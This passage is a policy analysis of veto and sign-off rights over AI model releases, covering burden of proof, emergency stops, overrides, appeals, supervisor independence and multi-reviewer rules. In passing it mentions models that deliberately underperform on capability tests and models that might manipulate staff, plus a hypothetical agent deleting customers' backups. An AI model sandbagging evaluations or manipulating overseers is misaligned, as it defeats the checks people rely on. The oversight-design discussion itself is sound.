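A chief executive can get round a veto by deciding that a model doesn't need approval, keeping bad test results from the holder, overruling her in private or replacing her. The holder can misuse the veto by refusing everything or demanding favours for a signature. Many rules that solve one of these problems make the other worse, because protecting a holder who stands up to the chief executive also protects one who is unreasonable.

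### The stage covered

A veto that applies only to releases leaves the company free to use a vetoed model internally. In the earlier bargaining example, this option lowered the maximum the chief executive would concede from 60 to 40. A veto that also covers internal use removes the option, so the veto holder can get better terms.

Stix and colleagues propose a separate board to oversee internal deployment. A team inside the company would test each highly advanced model before anyone there used it, and report to the board. The board would decide whether the company may use the model, who gets access and for what. It could read usage logs, audit permissions and ask outside experts for more tests. Its members would be independent experts or, if the models became a national-security concern, government officials.

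Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders because employees have stronger conflicts of interest, but note that others may be able to disband or overrule an outside board, as happened at OpenAI. They call the design a first prototype and report no trial of it. Their main evidence is that governments already control the handling of dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides before anyone sells a product.

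A veto that covers more stages requires more decisions. A company may release only a few models a year but change who can use its internal models every week. A board that had to approve each change would slow down research or start signing without reading. Stix and colleagues would require safeguards only when a model crosses a set level of capability. That saves time, but a model that deliberately underperforms in tests could score below that level, so they also want tests for such deception.

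### The burden of proof

If the veto holder has to prove that a model is dangerous, missing evidence favours release, as Thiokol's engineers found in 1986. Requiring the developer to prove that the model is safe strengthens the holder's position when evidence is missing.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, puts the burden on the developer. She imagines that the US government has brought all work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that at least matches people at every mental task) into one project. A board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, would oversee it. The engineers would need the board's approval at four points:

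- before the first stage of training
- after that stage
- before internal use
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

Each time, they would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. Approval would take a supermajority.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that a single national project would probably have to pause. Such a project could do that without losing customers to a domestic rival, but a private company might have to pause for years while others continued. A milder rule would let a developer go ahead once it had completed an agreed list of tests and the veto holder had found no specific fault. The developer would know what it had to do, but the holder could not act on a danger that the tests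 did not cover.

### Silence and time limits

Under a sign-off right, silence from the holder means no. Under a veto right, it means yes.

A veto holder whose silence blocks a release can stop it without giving a reason. If her silence counts as approval after 30 days, the developer has an incentive to send her thousands of pages on the first day and answer her questions slowly. One compromise is to start the 30 days only when she has every document on an agreed list, and to send the decision to the board if she then misses the deadline. Someone neutral would have to judge whether the documents were complete.

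If a refusal can last only a limited time, its holder can demand less for lifting it, because the developer can wait. But a short stop is easier to allow. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, through a contact person who carries out the order. That person would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

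The employee would then have to justify the stop, perhaps within an hour, to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior government official would hear of it a few hours later. Only the board could order a long pause. A false alarm would therefore delay the project by about an hour, so a junior engineer could be wrong without doing much harm.

Hastings-Woodhouse worries that saboteurs might fake safety concerns. She mentions a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, but it might be too slow in an emergency. She also suggests that the board might need a supermajority to resume training, but if that meant four votes out of five, two members could keep the project shut. Her evidence comes from interviews with experts and comparisons with other fields, such as Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line.

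A developer can also outpace reviewers by starting the next model before they have understood the last one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they spend building and checking each model. Those figures could reveal the problem, provided that the contents of each review are fixed in advance. If the building time fell from ten months to five while the review still took four, reviewers would have one month to spare before the next model arrived instead of six.

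Neither time shows whether a model is safe, because a review's length does not determine its quality. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned about *review debt*, the unresolved findings a company carries from one generation into the next. They want each company to announce in advance which tests, incidents and open questions it must deal with before its next major step. The supervisor would use that list, rather than the two times, to judge whether the company has to wait. A company could still cheat by defining the review too narrowly, so the supervisor would eventually keep the records and an independent body would define what counts as a complete review.

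### Overrides and appeals

An override protects a company when the veto holder is wrong. But if the override is private, few people find out that the executive was warned, which protects him if he was wrong to use it.

Besides naming anyone who overrode a warning, Rosenbacke and colleagues would make a named person, rather than a committee, responsible for every important decision. They would also have each company publish a list of who holds each power, who can override it and which body must be told of an override. When NASA's administrator overrode his safety chief before the 2006 shuttle flight, everyone knew who had accepted the risk.

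Publicity can give even an adviser some leverage. In Sweden, a council of senior judges comments on proposed laws before parliament votes. The judges cannot block a law, but the public can see when the government ignores their advice. With AI models, publishing a detailed warning could help attackers, which is one reason to keep the evidence out of the public summary. A holder could also object to everything to protect her own record, knowing that someone else would overrule her.

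An appeal differs from an override because the person who hears it should be independent of both sides. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, include one in a plan for universities. They want to stop the military from using AI research in harmful ways, and they call an institutional veto a "governance primitive", meaning a basic building block of governance. The plan concerns transfers of research, not product releases, but its rules are unusually specific:

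- A committee of eight would include researchers, ethics or policy experts, a lawyer and representatives of affected communities.
- It could block a transfer only on grounds set in advance, such as use in weapons without meaningful human control.
- A veto would need five votes, a decision within 30 days and published reasons.
- An appeals board with outside experts could reverse the veto for errors of fact or procedure.
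- The committee would reconsider each veto every year.
- The law and university rules would forbid retaliation against people who used the veto.

Sahoo and colleagues support the plan with a small mathematical model and, more usefully, with precedents. For example, medical researchers in the United States need approval from a review board before they experiment on people. Sahoo and colleagues credit these boards with preventing serious abuses, but say the boards vary in quality and ignore harm to people outside the study.

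The model is weak evidence because Sahoo and colleagues assume its conclusion by setting the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce to 100% when there is a veto. Without a veto, the share is α^(*n*−1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of actors in the chain and α is the chance that each of them coordinates. With the default values of *n* = 6 and α = 0.95, that is about 13%.

Their plan does not specify whether the model can be released during an appeal. If it can, the harm may be done before the appeals board decides. If the model stays blocked, the developer loses sales even if it wins, which gave Anthropic good reason to settle over Fable 5. A quick appeal reduces both problems, but only if the board already has people who can understand the evidence.

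### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the holder

A veto holder whose job depends on the chief executive has less leverage than her formal powers suggest. The Qualified Person in medicine is better protected because the regulator finds out if the company suddenly replaces her.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and put an independent supervisor inside each AI company. The supervisor could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set capability, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the companies would pay into a common fund so that none of them paid its own supervisor.

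This would not make the supervisor fully independent. She would still need the company's help to understand its models, and many people with the right skills have worked for an AI company or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor can join the company she supervised. Both rules would probably make it harder to recruit good people.

Under the plan, only the independent body could extend an emergency stop, but it would need very different staff to decide whether a stop should continue. The draft terms describe five to seven people who would judge companies' published answers about who is in control and would not inspect models.

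The supervisor's power would at first come from a contract. A company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract or move the work abroad, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight needs a law. They would also delay the binding stops until enough companies had signed, so that early signers would not fall behind.

The design draws on governance theory and fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine. The authors call these mechanisms illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors develop tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea.

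### What embedded evaluators can see and do

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators employee-level access. Evaluators with that access could in principle see problems that never appear in a published report, including those in training runs and internal deployment. OpenAI's first agreements did not provide that level of access.

Neither promise lets an evaluator stop anything. Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders and, finally, to freezing a product. They also fear that the exceptions in an evaluator's contract could grow until they cover the most important parts of the company's work.

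Embedded evaluators could still help someone who does have the power to stop a release. If evaluators could report directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, the committee would get better information without a new law or veto. The company might respond by showing the evaluators less, so the committee would also need to hear about every time the company refused them access.

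### Rehearsing a stop

A veto holder who has never used the veto may find out in an emergency that the procedure doesn't work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that her project's data centres would be cut off from outside networks for security, so even the president would have to go through a designated person inside to shut down a training run. A rehearsal would show whether that person could be reached at night and knew what to do.

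The US government already runs similar rehearsals with CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, and the target in current exercises is under ten minutes. A short rehearsal at an AI company would interrupt some work, but it would do far less damage than a failed emergency stop.

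A veto holder can have practice using its powers and still be unwilling to use the veto. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Adding more holders

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for anyone who must agree before a change can happen. His theory predicts that adding a veto player can make change harder but never easier, because any deal must then satisfy one more party.

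Suppose a safety team signs off on a model only if its safeguards score at least 70. Adding a second veto holder who requires at least 50 makes no difference. But if the second holder is a business partner who won't sell a model scoring above 60, because stricter safeguards would annoy customers, no release can satisfy both.

Requiring more signatures for a release can make a company more cautious, but doing the same for a recall can leave a dangerous model on sale, because any one signatory could block the recall. It may therefore be sensible to require several people's approval for a release but let any one of them order a temporary recall.

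*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a plan for AI chips that would enforce international rules. A small group of major states would have to agree unanimously on any change. This would protect each state from changes imposed by the others, but the state most willing to take risks could block every new restriction.

The rules would also expire after, say, three months, and the chips would lock if no new rules replaced them. One state could then demand concessions by threatening to let everyone's chips lock. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the old rules. With only three states, two could still join forces against the third. Their analysis is theoretical, but a similar rule could let an AI company keep selling its old model if the veto holders could not agree on a new one.

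Requiring a set number of holders to agree is a compromise between one veto and unanimity. Suppose a company has three reviewers like the good one in the earlier calculation, who catches 80% of dangerous releases and wrongly stops 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. As before, one release in twenty is dangerous and a refusal costs $300 million.

| Who must approve a release | Dangerous releases stopped | Harmless releases stopped | Average gain per release if the harm is $5 billion | Average gain if the harm is $50 billion |
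|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% | $160 million | $1.96 billion |
| All three | 99.2% | 27.1% | $156 million | $2.39 billion |
| Any two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | $203 million | $2.22 billion |

Requiring approval from two of the three reviewers leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than relying on a single reviewer. Unanimity is the best rule only when the possible harm is very large. But if all three rely on the same flawed company report, they may all make the same mistake, and three approvals then give no more protection than one. Each reviewer might also read less carefully because she expects the others to catch any problem.

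### A contested release under three new rules

Suppose a committee can delay any release by a month, but the chief executive can overrule it in private. The company plans to launch an AI agent on 1 October. On 20 September, a tester finds that the agent sometimes deletes a customer's backup files when it gets stuck. Engineers need until 1 November to fix this. The chief executive estimates a 5% chance of a disaster that would do $6 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $2 billion.

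He can wait, overrule the committee, or launch on time and remove the danger by leaving out the function that handles files. The table shows what each option would cost the company on average.

| Option | If overrides are private | If overrides are public |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule the committee | $100 million | $250 million |
| Launch without the file function | $150 million | $150 million |
| Wait for the fix | $300 million | $300 million |

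Under the original rules, he overrules the committee. This is bad for the public even if his estimate is right, because the average harm is $300 million and the safer launch would cost only $150 million.

**The first change** is to publish every override with the name of the person responsible and his reasons. Customers and courts would then know that he had been warned. If this raises the company's loss in a disaster to $4 billion and immediately costs it $50 million in sales, the safer launch becomes his cheapest option.

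He can still avoid a public override if the committee never hears about the fault. The tester reports to a manager, who could dismiss the fault as minor until after the launch. **The second change** is therefore to have testers send serious findings to the committee and their managers at the same time.

The chief executive could also replace the committee's chair on 25 September with someone more willing. **The third change** allows only an outside body to remove a member, and only for misconduct or neglect.

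With all three changes, the agent comes out on 1 October without the file function and gets it on 1 November. The committee never uses its power to delay, and there is no override to publish.

Under the new rules, a false alarm from the tester costs the company $150 million, while under the old rules the chief executive could have ignored it. With $6 billion at stake, the safer launch is worth its cost if the chance of a disaster is above 2.5%. If the publicity from an override cost the company only $120 million, the chief executive would still overrule the committee, and only a veto he couldn't override would stop him.

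### Protection against abuse

A veto holder, such as a business partner, could block a release to get a better price. To prevent this, the rules can list the dangers that justify a refusal and require every condition for approval to address one of them. A fixed list will miss new dangers, so the holder could also have the power to order a short emergency stop for unlisted ones. The stop would lapse unless an independent body extended it.

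Blanket caution is harder to prevent, because after a refusal people rarely learn whether the model was harmless. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the veto holder by how she reached her decision rather than by its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether she considered the evidence, stated what she did not know and answered warnings in writing. This would protect her if she carefully approved a release that went wrong. They should examine her refusals too, or she would still have a reason to refuse whenever she was unsure.

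Political misuse is a particular danger when a government holds the veto, as Anthropic's supporters argued after the Fable 5 order. Published grounds, independent appeals and expiry dates make misuse harder. Sahoo and colleagues accept that some abuse may still happen but think an imperfect veto is better than none, which is true only if the abuse does less harm than the veto prevents.

Their plan also shows how easily such a power can grow. They insist the veto should not cover publication, but one of their sample grant conditions requires the committee to review research before it is published. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, though she admits the two overlap.

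A chief executive may welcome a sign-off right because it gives him someone else to blame. Under Sweden's constitution of 1809, a decision by the king was void unless a minister also signed it, and the minister then answered for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent for making someone responsible for each decision, but it also let the king avoid responsibility.

An AI company could have its chief executive and the veto holder sign different statements. The chief executive would confirm that he had chosen to release the model and had given the veto holder all the relevant evidence. The veto holder would confirm only that this evidence met the agreed standard. If the chief executive had hidden a test result, the veto holder's signature would not protect him.
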